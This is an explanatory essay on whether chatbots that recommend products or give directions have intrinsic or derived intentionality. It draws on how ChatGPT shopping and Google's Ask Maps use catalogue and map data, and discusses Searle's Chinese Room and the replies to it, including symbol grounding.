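# Intrinsic and derived intentionality in chatbots that recommend products or give directions

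## What does it mean for a chatbot's recommendation or route to be about something?

Intentionality is the property of being about, or directed at, something. A belief that the station lies north of the river has it, as do a sentence in a guidebook and a street map, but the river itself is not about anything. Franz Brentano revived the medieval term in 1874, when he argued that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object and that no physical phenomenon is. A chatbot is a computer program running on physical machines, yet it produces sentences such as "this shoe comes in a wide fitting" and "turn left at the bridge", which seem to be about shoes and bridges. Philosophers disagree over whether that aboutness is the machine's own, comes from the people who build, train and use the machine, or does not exist at all.

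Intentionality means being about something, which is broader than intending to do something. An intention to buy shoes is an intentional state, but so are beliefs, fears, hopes, memories and perceptions. Someone who believes that the station is closed has a belief about the station but need not be planning anything. Whether a chatbot's sentence is about a shoe is therefore a separate question from whether the chatbot intends to sell the shoe.

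The content of a state or sentence is what it represents as being so, for instance that the shoe costs $89. Reference is the relation between a word or phrase and the particular thing it picks out. "The cheapest shoe on the list" and "the blue shoe with the roomy toe" may refer to the same shoe, but they differ in content, so a shopper can learn something by discovering that they do. A phrase can also have content when it refers to nothing. A chatbot may recommend a shoe that no manufacturer ever made, and the reader still understands the recommendation well enough to look for it.

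What a word refers to often depends on the circumstances. Google's *Introducing new routing features*, an announcement for software developers, describes a traveller leaving Los Angeles Airport who asks for "union station". Many American cities have a Union Station, so Google's language model, Gemini, has to select the one in Los Angeles before any route to it can be right or wrong.

To misrepresent something is to represent it falsely. If a merchant raises a price to $109 on Monday and the chatbot still gives $89 on Tuesday, its sentence misrepresents the price. A blank screen after a server failure also lets the shopper down, but it cannot be false because it represents nothing. Any theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation, and simple theories often fail to. For example, if a signal stood for whatever caused it, the "$89" on the screen would correctly represent the out-of-date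 database entry that caused it, and no signal could ever be wrong.

### Searle's three cases

The American philosopher John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), used three remarks about thirst to distinguish ways people talk about intentional states. A person who has drunk nothing all day says, "I am thirsty." A gardener looks at dry grass and says, "My lawn is thirsty." A third speaker says that the French sentence "J'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty."

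The thirsty person's desire is a desire to drink, whether or not anyone else notices or describes it. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality. The lawn has no desire. It wilts without water and recovers with it, a little as an animal would, but the gardener who calls it thirsty is using a figure of speech. Searle calls such talk as-if intentionality, and he does not regard it as a weak form of the real thing. The French sentence has a meaning, and a student who translates it as "I am very tired" has made a mistake. But the sounds and ink marks have that meaning only because French speakers use them that way. Searle calls this derived intentionality, and maps and road signs have it too.

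A single shopping exchange can contain all three kinds of intentionality. The shopper wants a shoe, and that desire is intrinsically about something. The sentence on the screen means that a certain shoe costs $89 because of the conventions of English, so its intentionality is derived. A shopper who complains that "the app wants my money" may be speaking figuratively, as the gardener does about the lawn. Much of the argument over chatbots is about whether the machine's inner workings have intrinsic intentionality like the shopper's, derived intentionality like the sentence's, or only the appearance of it, like the lawn.

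Many authors, including John Haugeland and Daniel Dennett, write "original" where Searle writes "intrinsic". Dennett used a story about a vending machine to argue that not even human beings have original intentionality. The word "intrinsic" can mislead, because in metaphysics an intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. A coin's mass is intrinsic in this sense, but its status as legal tender is not. Externalists about content hold that what a person is thinking about depends partly on causes and social practices outside that person. If they are right, a commuter's thought about her local station is not intrinsic in the metaphysician's sense, since it depends on her past dealings with that station. It may still be original, because nobody else's interpretation gave the thought its object. The distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality requires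 only that intrinsic aboutness not come from someone else's use or interpretation.

### A running shoe for wide feet

A user types, "I need a running shoe for wide feet, under $150." The text goes to a language model, a neural network that continues text. During pretraining, engineers had the network predict each next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and after each prediction they adjusted its internal numbers slightly to make the actual next piece more likely. In a later stage, training on human feedback, people compared the model's answers, or a second model imitated their judgments, and the engineers adjusted the numbers again to favour the answers that people preferred.

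A network with that history has been trained on a lot of writing about shoes, but not on this morning's prices, so the chatbot looks them up. The model produces a short piece of text in a fixed format, which ordinary software treats as a query to a catalogue. The software adds the results to the model's input, and the model then writes an answer.

OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* describes what ChatGPT uses to recommend products. It uses the request and its context, including what it has stored about the user from earlier conversations. It also uses structured product data, such as prices and descriptions, from OpenAI and outside providers, along with what the model produces before it sees any new search results. If the user states a budget, ChatGPT gives more weight to price when choosing products. Because merchants describe the same product differently, the model may write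 its own simplified titles and descriptions. It may also summarise reviews from public websites, which OpenAI does not verify.

Merchants supply much of the product data. According to OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), retailers such as Target and Nordstrom send their catalogues in a shared technical format, and products from Shopify shops are added automatically. Purchases take place at the merchant's checkout. Amazon is an exception among the large retailers because it blocks OpenAI's crawlers. Digiday's *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers* reports that ChatGPT relies on deal-tracking websites for Amazon's discounts and prices. Google (2026) told shoppers in India that its own product database has more than 50 billion listings and that it updates 2 billion of them every hour.

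Suppose the chatbot answers, "This shoe comes in a wide fitting and costs $89." The parts of that sentence may come from people who have no connection to each other. The $89 started as an entry in a merchant's records. OpenAI cautions that the price in a first answer is usually that of the first merchant on the list, who may not be the cheapest, and that a merchant's price changes can take time to show up. The words "wide fitting" may come from the merchant's description, from runners' reviews, or from what the model learned about the brand in pretraining.

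The labels that ChatGPT puts on product pictures are a good example of derived content. A shopper would naturally read "Budget-friendly" as a claim about price, but OpenAI explains on its help page that the label might mean only that reviewers often mention good value. OpenAI is stating how users should read the label, as a mapmaker does for symbols in a legend. Most shoppers will never see that page, though, and it is open to question whether the label means what OpenAI says or what shoppers ordinarily take it to mean.

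### The way to the station

Another user asks, "How do I walk to the station from here?" The best-documented service for such questions is Google's Ask Maps. *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026) announced the service, which puts a Gemini chatbot inside Google Maps and draws on information about more than 300 million places. It began in the United States and India in March 2026, and in November *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking* (Steele, 2026) reported its extension to over 30 European countries.

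Google also sells map data to developers who want to build chatbots. According to its instructions, when a user asks a question about a place, the model detects this and calls the mapping tool, which fetches data from Google Maps. The model then writes a reply with links to its sources. Google calls this "grounding". Philosophers use the same word for whatever connects symbols to things in the world rather than only to other symbols, and it is an open question whether a database lookup does that.

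Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, a specification for programs that call its services, describes what a model sends to the map tool and what the tool returns. The model has to supply an origin and a destination, each as an address, a pair of coordinates or a place ID (a code Google assigns to a particular place). For a walking route, it also has to set the travel mode, because the default is driving. If a place name is ambiguous and the user has named no region, the model should pass on the name unchanged, with coordinates near the intended area, rather than guess. The tool returns the distance in metres, the travel time in seconds and, on request, an encoded line that a program can draw on a map.

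That list contains no left or right turns. Google instructs the model not to invent turn-by-turn directions and to tell the user when the tool has found no route. A chatbot that followed these instructions could tell the walker that the station is 900 metres away, about twelve minutes on foot, and show the route on a map. It could add "turn left at the bridge" only if it got that information from another source.

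A related Google service does produce turn-by-turn directions. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Maps in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* includes a sample answer for a guest at the Hilton on Sixth Avenue in New York who wants to walk to Carmine's, a restaurant on West 44th Street. The answer is to head south on Sixth Avenue, turn right onto West 44th and look for the restaurant on the left, a walk of about half a mile. Yet Google Cloud lists only duration, distance and the encoded line as the route data returned, and does not explain how the model gets from these to "turn right". The model may work out the turn from the line and the addresses, or it may rely on what it learned about Manhattan in pretraining. The difference matters a good deal for any claim that the model itself represents streets.

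Either way, "turn right" is true or false of Manhattan. Had the model written "turn left", the guest would have walked in the wrong direction, towards Fifth Avenue. The map may be wrong, and Google requires developers to warn users that its walking routes are still in testing and may lack clear pavements or footpaths. The model's sentence may also differ from the map. Google's *Maps Experience agent tools* tells developers that a model's final response might not contain the exact information that the mapping service returned.

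### How the companies keep advertising apart

If a chatbot's sentences get their content from people, advertisers could be among those people. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes how the company separates ads from the chatbot's answers. Ads run on different systems from the chat model, and advertisers cannot shape or rank the answers. The ads are labeled, appear below the answer, and are shown only to users of the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. By default the model cannot access the ads on the user's screen, so a shopper who asks about one must first share it with the chatbot.

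The influence of commercial partnerships is less clear. Until November 2026, OpenAI stated on its shopping page that product results were not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". AdExchanger's *OpenAI's New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* reports that OpenAI has removed those words and now states only that product results are not ads, and explains on the page how it selects them. The article mentions the suspicion that OpenAI is making room for paid influence, and calls this the cynical reading. The new wording does not show that any merchant has bought a place in the results.

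In *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026), Google announced tests in which an ad can appear as an item in a list of recommendations in AI Mode, its conversational search service. The item is labeled "Sponsored", and Gemini writes an explanation of the product. Google has been more cautious with Ask Maps. At the feature's launch, a Google product manager confirmed that paid listings did not then affect its suggestions, according to Jacobs, in *Google Maps gets conversational with Gemini-powered "Ask Maps"*. In August, PPC Land's *Google Maps gains food ordering through Square and Toast* noted that Google had still not described any advertising inside the feature.

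None of this affects whether the sentences are about shoes. "This shoe comes in a wide fitting" has the same content and truth value in a paid listing as in an unpaid one. Payment gives the shopper a reason to ask why this shoe is on the screen and not another one, which is a question about somebody's intentions in the everyday sense.

### Three questions that people confuse

Someone who asks whether a chatbot's recommendation is about a shoe may be asking whether the sentence on the screen has content. They may instead be asking whether some pattern of activity in the network stands for the shoe, and whether it does so without an engineer or user assigning it that role. Or they may be asking whether the system has beliefs and desires, so that it believes the shoe is wide and wants the shopper to be comfortable.

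A road sign shows that the answers can differ. A sign with an arrow and the words "Station 400 m" has real but derived content, and that content can be false. If a lorry knocks the sign round to face the other way, it will send people in the wrong direction. Yet nothing in the aluminium behind the paint stands for the station. The sign has no mind, so it doesn't believe that the station is near or want anyone to catch a train.

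A system can have internal states with content without having beliefs. Some cells in the visual cortex fire when an edge at a certain angle falls on a certain part of the retina. Neuroscientists commonly describe these cells as representing the edge, but nobody thinks a single cell believes anything. Similarly, an internal state of a language model might represent a street even if the model has no beliefs about streets.

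A road sign informs people without knowing anything, and it means something without understanding it. It is therefore a counterexample to two common arguments about chatbots, that a chatbot must know a price because it told the user the price, and that its words mean nothing because it understands nothing. Both arguments confuse whether words inform or have meaning with whether their source knows or understands anything. Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese Room, is about understanding. In it, a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read, and the notes he hands out are good Chinese even though he doesn't understand them.

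A chatbot's words, however, originate differently from a road sign's. A highway engineer chose the words on the sign with that station in mind. Nobody at OpenAI was thinking of this shopper, and quite possibly no human being had ever composed the sentence she reads. If its content is derived, it derives from many different people: the merchant who entered the price, the runners who wrote reviews, the people who wrote the pretraining text, and the shopper herself as she reads. Far more also happens inside a language model than inside a road sign, and only an investigation of the model can establish whether any of it has content.

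Some philosophers answer yes to all three questions. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They consider eight alleged deficiencies, including having only derived intentionality, and argue that none of them shows otherwise. They still ask separately whether models can speak a language, have beliefs, have desires, have knowledge, pursue goals and act intentionally.

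Cappelen and Dever also reject two quick arguments that chatbots have no mind. The first is that a model just continues text. They reply that a model can continue text and also do more, as a hundred-dollar bill is dyed fibre and also money. The second is that chatbots perform badly. They reply that this is poor evidence, since small children also give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts. Both objections are sound, but they don't establish that chatbots do have minds. A chatbot may have internal states that represent the streets and still send a walker the wrong way, or it may give her correct directions by repeating what a mapping service supplied.

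## Does the Chinese Room show that a chatbot understands nothing it says?

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate it, most readers will say no, although the story doesn't say. Schank's programs could give the same answer because the programmers had given them information about what usually happens in restaurants. A shopping chatbot does something similar when it leaves sandals off its list for a user who mentions a marathon.

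Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used Schank's work to attack what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands a story and that the program explains how people understand it. He did not object to the more modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

### The man in the room

Searle imagines being locked in a room and handed a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and might not be able to tell it from Japanese. He then receives a second batch, with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols by shape alone, which is all he means by "formal". Finally, he receives a third batch, with more English rules for choosing which shapes to pass back out in response.

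He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch "a script," the second "a story" and the third "questions," or that they call the symbols he returns "answers" and the English rules "a program." The programmers get so good at writing rules, and he gets so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also receives stories and questions in English and answers those equally well, because he understands them. In the Chinese case he can give the correct reply about the hamburger without knowing that there is a hamburger in the story.

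*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the set-up tendentious, because it treats a language with 1.3 billion native speakers as the model of unintelligible writing. The reasoning would be the same for a Chinese speaker shut in with Finnish. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
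2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. A man could follow any other program by hand in the same way and still not understand Chinese.
5. Therefore no program is enough, by itself, for understanding Chinese.

Searle draws his conclusion about intentionality in general: running a program is never by itself sufficient for it. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees. For example, he understands English fully, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. He argues that a computer has zero understanding, as he does of Chinese, rather than partial understanding, as he does of German.

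Searle denies only that anything could think solely because it runs the right program. He thinks brains are machines that think, and he allows that an artificial machine might think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He considers it an empirical question whether other materials could have those powers.

### Doors that know when to open

People often say that an automatic door knows when to open, or that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature. Searle explains this by saying that "in artifacts we extend our own intentionality". Tools serve human purposes, so people naturally talk as though the tools had purposes and knowledge of their own.

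Suppose a chatbot passes over a $170 shoe and recommends one at $89, and the shopper remarks that it knew her budget. On Searle's account, she is talking about the chatbot the way people talk about an automatic door that "knows" when to open. The "89" is a price in dollars to the merchant who entered it and to the shopper, who has the budget in mind. Searle gives the example of a computer that types "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" but has no idea that "4" means four. He says that any intentionality the computer seems to have is in the minds of the people who program it and use it.

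This is a plausible account of why people talk as they do, but it cannot show that such talk is always figurative. People also say that a dog knows when it is dinner time, and Searle accepts that dogs have intentionality. He says himself that such attributions prove nothing. To show that the shopper is speaking figuratively, one therefore has to rely on the Chinese Room argument.

### The systems reply

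The most common objection is that the whole system understands Chinese, and that this system includes the man, his ledger of rules, his scratch paper and his stacks of symbols. People who make this reply reject premise 2, because they hold that the man is only part of what runs the program, as a processor is part of a computer.

Müller, in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), agrees that "the system does not understand" does not follow from "the man does not understand". He thinks the argument survives as the task of explaining how a system could understand Chinese when the part of it that handles the symbols does not.

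Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room to work outdoors. Everything in the system would then be in him, but he still would not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle concludes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no system that is merely a part of him can understand it either.

That repairs premise 2, because the man now carries out the whole program, but the last step is doubtful because part of a person can do something that the person cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports a counterexample from the philosopher Jack Copeland, in which parts of a cricketer's brain may solve tensor equations so that he can catch the ball, although he does not know how to solve them.

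Several philosophers have concluded that one head could contain two minds. David Cole and Ned Block compare the man who has memorised the rules to a case of multiple personality. If someone asks him in Chinese how tall he is, what he had for breakfast or what he thinks of Mao, the answers will not describe his own height, breakfast or opinions, because his beliefs and memories play no part in producing them. Cole adds that one program might answer in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories in each language, while each apparent speaker denied knowing the other's language. He argues that anyone who understands the Chinese would be distinct from the man carrying out the instructions, so the man's failure to understand it is not evidence that nobody does.

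This version of the reply rejects premise 1 because running the program might produce understanding in an agent other than the one running it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives chatbots and video-game characters as examples of such "virtual" agents. The same model may advise a shopper in English while directing a walker in Korean, with no information passing between the two conversations. If there is any understanding, it might belong to the hardware, the model or a separate agent in each conversation.

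Searle foresaw something like this. Even if the man contains two subsystems, he says, the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He accuses his opponents of assuming what they have to prove, because their only reason for believing in a second mind is that the answers are good.

Searle's accusation is fair against anyone who claims to have shown that the system understands, but his own answer also assumes what is in dispute. "Squiggle" and "squoggle" describe how the symbols look to the man, and the two sides disagree about whether anything else in his head grasps more than that. The stalemate is worse for Searle than for his critics, because he set out to prove that there is no understanding, and they need only the possibility that there is some.

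Searle also objects that if having an input, an output and a program in between were enough for a mind, his stomach might have one. It takes in food, transforms it and passes on the results, and someone could describe this as information processing. Supporters of the systems reply therefore need a principled way to distinguish the stomach from the part of him that answers in Chinese. The obvious answer is that only that part runs a program for conversation, but Searle later denied that anything runs a program except relative to an observer's interpretation.

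### Water pipes and artificial neurons

Schank's programs worked nothing like a brain. Supporters of the brain-simulator reply imagine one that copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions about it. If she understands the story, it seems arbitrary to deny that the machine running the program does too. Supporters of this reply can accept everything Searle says about Schank's programs but reject premise 4, that the result carries over to every other program.

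Searle finds the brain simulator reply strange coming from supporters of strong AI, who had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He then changes the room so that the man operates a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The rules tell the man which valves to open, and after all the right "firings" a Chinese answer comes out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation reproduces the pattern of the firings but not the causal powers by which neurons produce understanding.

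The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle's evidence changes between the original room and the version with pipes. In the original he could appeal to his own ignorance of Chinese, but with the pipes he relies on the intuition that plumbing does not understand anything. Critics have good reasons to distrust that intuition. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and decides that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they are far too slow for anyone to see. Daniel Dennett and Steven Pinker likewise suspect that the room fails to impress people partly because it is so slow. Tim Maudlin disagrees about speed, arguing that a very slow system could still think.

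A different thought experiment is harder for Searle to answer. Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one at a time. As each one fails, surgeons replace it with an artificial neuron, which Searle controls by radio from his room by following a program. Each replacement does just what the old neuron did, so Otto goes on talking as before. If Searle is right, Otto must at some point stop meaning anything by his words. It is hard to say when that would happen, and Otto would never report it.

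Searle's general answer to such cases is that a simulation is not the thing it simulates. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, and simulated lactation produces no milk. But some simulations are instances of what they simulate. In 1948 Alan Turing described a chess program written out on paper for a person to follow. That person can beat an opponent at chess without knowing that the symbols he writes down are chess moves. Whether Searle's answer applies to understanding depends largely on whether understanding requires a particular chemistry, as milk does, or only moves that stand in the right relations, as chess does.

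Searle assumes that intentionality is like milk, which a computer simulation of lactation cannot produce. He calls it a biological phenomenon and says that stones, wind and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff to have it, but he never identifies the property that neurons have and pipes lack. His answer to the brain-simulator reply, which holds that a program simulating a Chinese speaker's neurons would understand Chinese, therefore comes close to begging the question. The dispute has limited bearing on present-day chatbots because a language model does not copy anyone's neurons. Even if the reply succeeded, it would show only that some possible program could understand Chinese.

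### Other minds

The only evidence anyone has that other people understand Chinese is what they say and do. If a computer could pass the same tests, consistency seems to require people to credit it with understanding too. This argument, called the other-minds reply, challenges the third premise, that the man does not understand Chinese.

It is a weak attack on that premise, because the man can explain in English that the symbols mean nothing to him. A critic would have to say that he understands Chinese without knowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry Hauser does object that even if it seems to Searle that he understands nothing, it doesn't follow that he really understands nothing. That is true, but it would be very peculiar for a man to have unconsciously mastered a whole language when he cannot translate one word of it.

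The other minds reply is stronger when applied to computers, because a computer, unlike the man in the room, cannot report in another language that it doesn't understand Chinese. Searle answers that he is asking what people attribute to others when they say they have minds, not how they know it. He argues that they must be attributing more than the right behaviour, because the behaviour can occur without understanding. This is a good answer if the room is a case of behaviour without understanding. But someone who thinks that the system in the room understands will not accept the example, so Searle's answer depends on whether the systems reply is right.

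Searle concedes that if a robot behaved just like a human being, he would find it rational, even irresistible, to believe that it had a mind. He would give up the belief only if he learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. But that discovery would justify giving up the belief only if he had already shown that a program cannot produce understanding.

A chatbot's own testimony does not help us decide whether it understands what it says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT answered that it understood English words. When the questioner brought up Searle, it answered that it did not truly understand meaning in the human sense. ChatGPT had learned from text that contained both opinions.

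### Does a wall run a word processor?

In 1984 Searle restated his argument without the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three premises: programs are purely formal (syntactic), human minds have contents (semantics), and syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it. Searle concluded that programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them. The room now served to support the third premise.

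Searle's critics, among them Dennett and the philosopher David Chalmers, replied that a running computer is more than syntax. A program does nothing until a computer runs it, and that computer is a physical device with millions of parts that act on one another. Chalmers parodied Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The parody shows that what is true of a written program need not be true of a machine that runs it, but it does not show that running a program produces meaning.

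The Chinese Room took it for granted that computers manipulate symbols. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle denied that this is a fact about the machine itself. Engineers define a computer by assigning 0s and 1s to its physical states, and people can assign them to anything. Searle wrote that some pattern in the movement of the molecules in his wall matches the structure of the word processor WordStar, so by the textbook definition the wall is running WordStar. He admitted that a stricter definition might exclude the wall, but he thought the deeper problem was that nothing is a symbol unless someone treats it as one. His example was a rock shaped like a chair, which does not function as a chair until someone uses it or regards it as one.

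Searle's 1990 argument is more radical than his 1980 argument about the Chinese symbols. According to the 1980 argument, the "$89" in the shoe recommendation has no meaning for the computer. If the 1990 argument is correct, the computer contains only voltages, which count as a numeral only because engineers and users interpret them that way. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) separates the two claims, since someone can accept the 1980 claim and reject the 1990 one.

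The best-known reply is *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996). Chalmers mainly argues against Hilary Putnam, who had offered a proof that any ordinary object runs any program. One such program alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice between 12:00 and 12:07, so we can call its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A and its states in the other three B. The rock has then gone through the sequence ABABABA.

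Chalmers objects that this captures only one run of the program. To run a program, a system must have physical states that correspond to the program's states, so that for every rule leading from a state P to a state Q, being in the physical counterpart of P would cause the system to enter the counterpart of Q. This must hold even for rules that are not used in a given run, and it must hold reliably despite small disturbances. The rock meets neither requirement. A shopping chatbot's computer does much better. Had the shopper typed $80 instead of $150, the same machinery would have gone through different states and, if it worked properly, left out the $89 shoe. That is true regardless of how anyone interprets the machine. It also distinguishes the chatbot in a principled way from Searle's stomach, which has no set of states that would reliably produce a different answer to a different question.

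The reply has drawbacks. Chalmers admits that any object containing a clock and a dial meets his conditions for running every program of a very simple kind that takes no input. *On implementing a computation* (Chalmers, 1994) develops the account for automata whose state consists of many separate parts, so that a physical system has to match much more structure. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* rejects the appeal to what a system would have done. The appeal is odd because the circuits that would have dealt with an $80 budget may have done nothing while the shopper waited, and it is hard to see how idle circuits could affect whether anything understood her.

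That oddity is more troubling for a theory of understanding than for a theory of computation. Whether a calculator is an adding machine depends on what it would show if someone pressed other keys, and that is quite ordinary. Chalmers is therefore more convincing about whether computers really compute. But running a program does not give the symbols a meaning, and a machine that really runs one could still be in the position of the man in the room.

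### From a rulebook to learned weights

Schank's team wrote their restaurant script by hand, and its few sentences of output rarely surprised them. No one wrote the rules a language model follows. Its weights, the numbers engineers adjust during training, contain no line specifying what happens when a hamburger arrives burned or which shoes suit a wide foot.

In principle, Searle's man could still do the work by multiplying and adding numbers instead of matching shapes. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) puts the size of a large language model at about a trillion weights. If the man used each weight once and did one multiplication a second, he would need about 32,000 years to produce a single word or part of a word. He would learn no Chinese from it, and he would have even less chance of learning any than before, since he might see only the numbers that stand for Chinese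 characters. Premise 3 is therefore as secure as it was in 1980. Searle meant his conclusion to cover any formal principles put into a computer, and multiplication by learned numbers is as formal as a rule about squiggles.

Some philosophers agreed with Searle about Schank's program but expected neural networks to be different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andy Clark held that a program like Schank's knows nothing about restaurants because it lacks the flexible inner structure of a brain, which networks might have. The Churchlands also thought that the room used the wrong kind of computation. If they are right, premise 4 fails for some networks. But they need to explain how the extra flexibility contributes to meaning. Better answers aren't enough, since the man in the room already gave perfect ones.

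Learning matters more to Searle's remark about artifacts. Schank's programmers had restaurants in mind when they wrote their script. If a language model's weights derive their content from anyone, they derive it mostly from the many people who wrote the training text, and the connection between those people's thoughts and a given weight is very indirect. On some theories, a state's history determines its content, so a learned state could have content that a hand-written rule lacks.

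The model is so large that people may also suspect it has just stored its answers. Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Most people feel sure that such a machine would understand nothing. This may make them more confident that the Chinese Room understands nothing either, because its rulebook is easy to picture as a very thick phrase book.

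Choi argues that the rulebook cannot be a phrase book. Someone outside the room may ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers. There are infinitely many pairs of numbers, so a table of all the answers would be infinitely long and could not fit in a physical book. If the rulebook can handle any such question, it must contain a method that works for numbers no one ever listed, such as multiplying digit by digit and carrying.

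Choi estimates that a table of every product up to 100 times 100 takes about 70,000 bits, while a ten-by-ten table and the rules for carrying take about 800 bits and cover numbers of any length. He says that a system "knows" a domain if the number of genuinely different answers it can give grows without limit while its own description stays the same size. A lookup table fails this test and counts as memorising. A multiplication procedure passes, and so does a language model, because it applies the same fixed weights at every step.

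A human examiner could not ask infinitely many questions or read out a number with a billion digits, so an argument about a test that people can actually set needs finite figures. Choi calculates that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible conversations of 100 words, and that storing a reply to each would take about 10^403 bits. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so no chatbot that converses freely can be working from a table of stored replies.

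A shopper can type a budget of $137.50, ask for a wide fitting and mention a sore left heel, and the chatbot will give a relevant answer to a request that quite possibly nobody has made before. It must be combining information by some general method, even if it has also memorised a good deal, so its shoe recommendation can't be dismissed as pure recall.

Computing an answer instead of looking it up in a table does not show that the chatbot understands the answer. Searle never said the rulebook was a table, and Schank's programs were not tables either. The man in the room can multiply Chinese numerals by following the rules for carrying without knowing that they are numerals. A clever man might eventually guess that they are, because arithmetic has a distinctive pattern, but he could not learn from a pattern of that kind that another symbol means "shoe".

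Choi claims to refute the premise that syntax is insufficient for semantics only where correct outputs can be specified, and he leaves understanding to future work. He also identifies intentionality with the existence of a general method that produces correct answers, and calls this a competing frame, not a refutation of Searle on Searle's own terms. By Choi's definition, a simple multiplication program knows multiplication, but Searle said that his adding machine understands "exactly nothing", and he would say the same of this program no matter how many products it can compute.

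Even if every premise of Searle's original argument is true, its conclusion is only about programs by themselves. To infer that a chatbot understands nothing, Searle needs a further claim, which he makes almost in passing, that a computer has nothing more than the man in the room, who understands nothing. This is true in the room by stipulation, because the man gets only shapes and rules. A working chatbot also has a training history and, when it recommends products or gives directions, live connections to catalogues and maps. When critics propose adding cameras and limbs, Searle replies that these would only send the man more symbols. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes researchers as still deeply divided over whether models understand what they read and write, and much of that disagreement is about whether such connections can supply more than symbols.

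## Do live catalogues, cameras and GPS connect a chatbot's words to the world?

The man in Searle's Chinese Room has only paper to work with. Supporters of the robot reply to Searle instead imagine a computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, which walks about, hammers nails, and eats and drinks. They conclude that such a robot would understand the word "hamburger" because it could see a hamburger as well as receive the word.

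Searle answers by imagining his room inside the robot, where he still matches Chinese symbols by shape. Unknown to him, some of the symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out work the motors in the robot's legs. He might walk the robot up to a lunch counter without knowing that he is controlling a robot or where it has gone. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* sums up his view by saying that cameras and microphones supply "just more Chinese", meaning more symbols he doesn't understand.

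Searle also points out that anyone who makes the robot reply by adding a camera is admitting that understanding takes causal relations with the outside world as well as the right program, whereas strong AI held that the program is enough. This is a good point against strong AI, but it does not help us decide whether a chatbot with access to a GPS receiver understands, because that chatbot has both the program and the causal relations.

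Searle's main answer is weaker because, like his answer to the systems reply, it relies on the man's ignorance. A person can see a hamburger even though no cell in their visual cortex knows that its signals started in an eye. If a causal link to the camera gave a symbol its meaning, it would do so whether or not the man knew about the link. But Searle is right that someone has to explain how the link could give the symbol meaning. The hamburger, the light, the lens and a voltage in a wire all help produce the symbol, and the wiring alone does not determine which of them it stands for.

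### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) turns this demand into a research problem by asking how the meaning of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system and not "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. She looks up one string of characters, finds another, looks that up too, and keeps going without ever finding out what anything means.

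Someone who already speaks English might eventually learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages from texts alone, but they had a first language and knew a good deal about the world. Harnad thinks no one could learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone, and that a program that only manipulates symbols faces the same task.

Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* requires less of a machine than Searle's Chinese Room does. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Searle was concerned with understanding, while Harnad wanted to know how a machine's symbols could be meaningful whether or not the machine understood them. Harnad was also hopeful that engineers could solve his problem.

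Only some words need their own connection to the world. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network that links each word to the words that define it. Nobody can learn the whole dictionary from definitions alone, because some definitions are circular. But a reader who already knows a suitable set of words can learn all the others, and the paper tries to extract such a set from real dictionaries. For example, a shopper who knows "shoe", "toe" and "room" can learn what a toe box is from one sentence.

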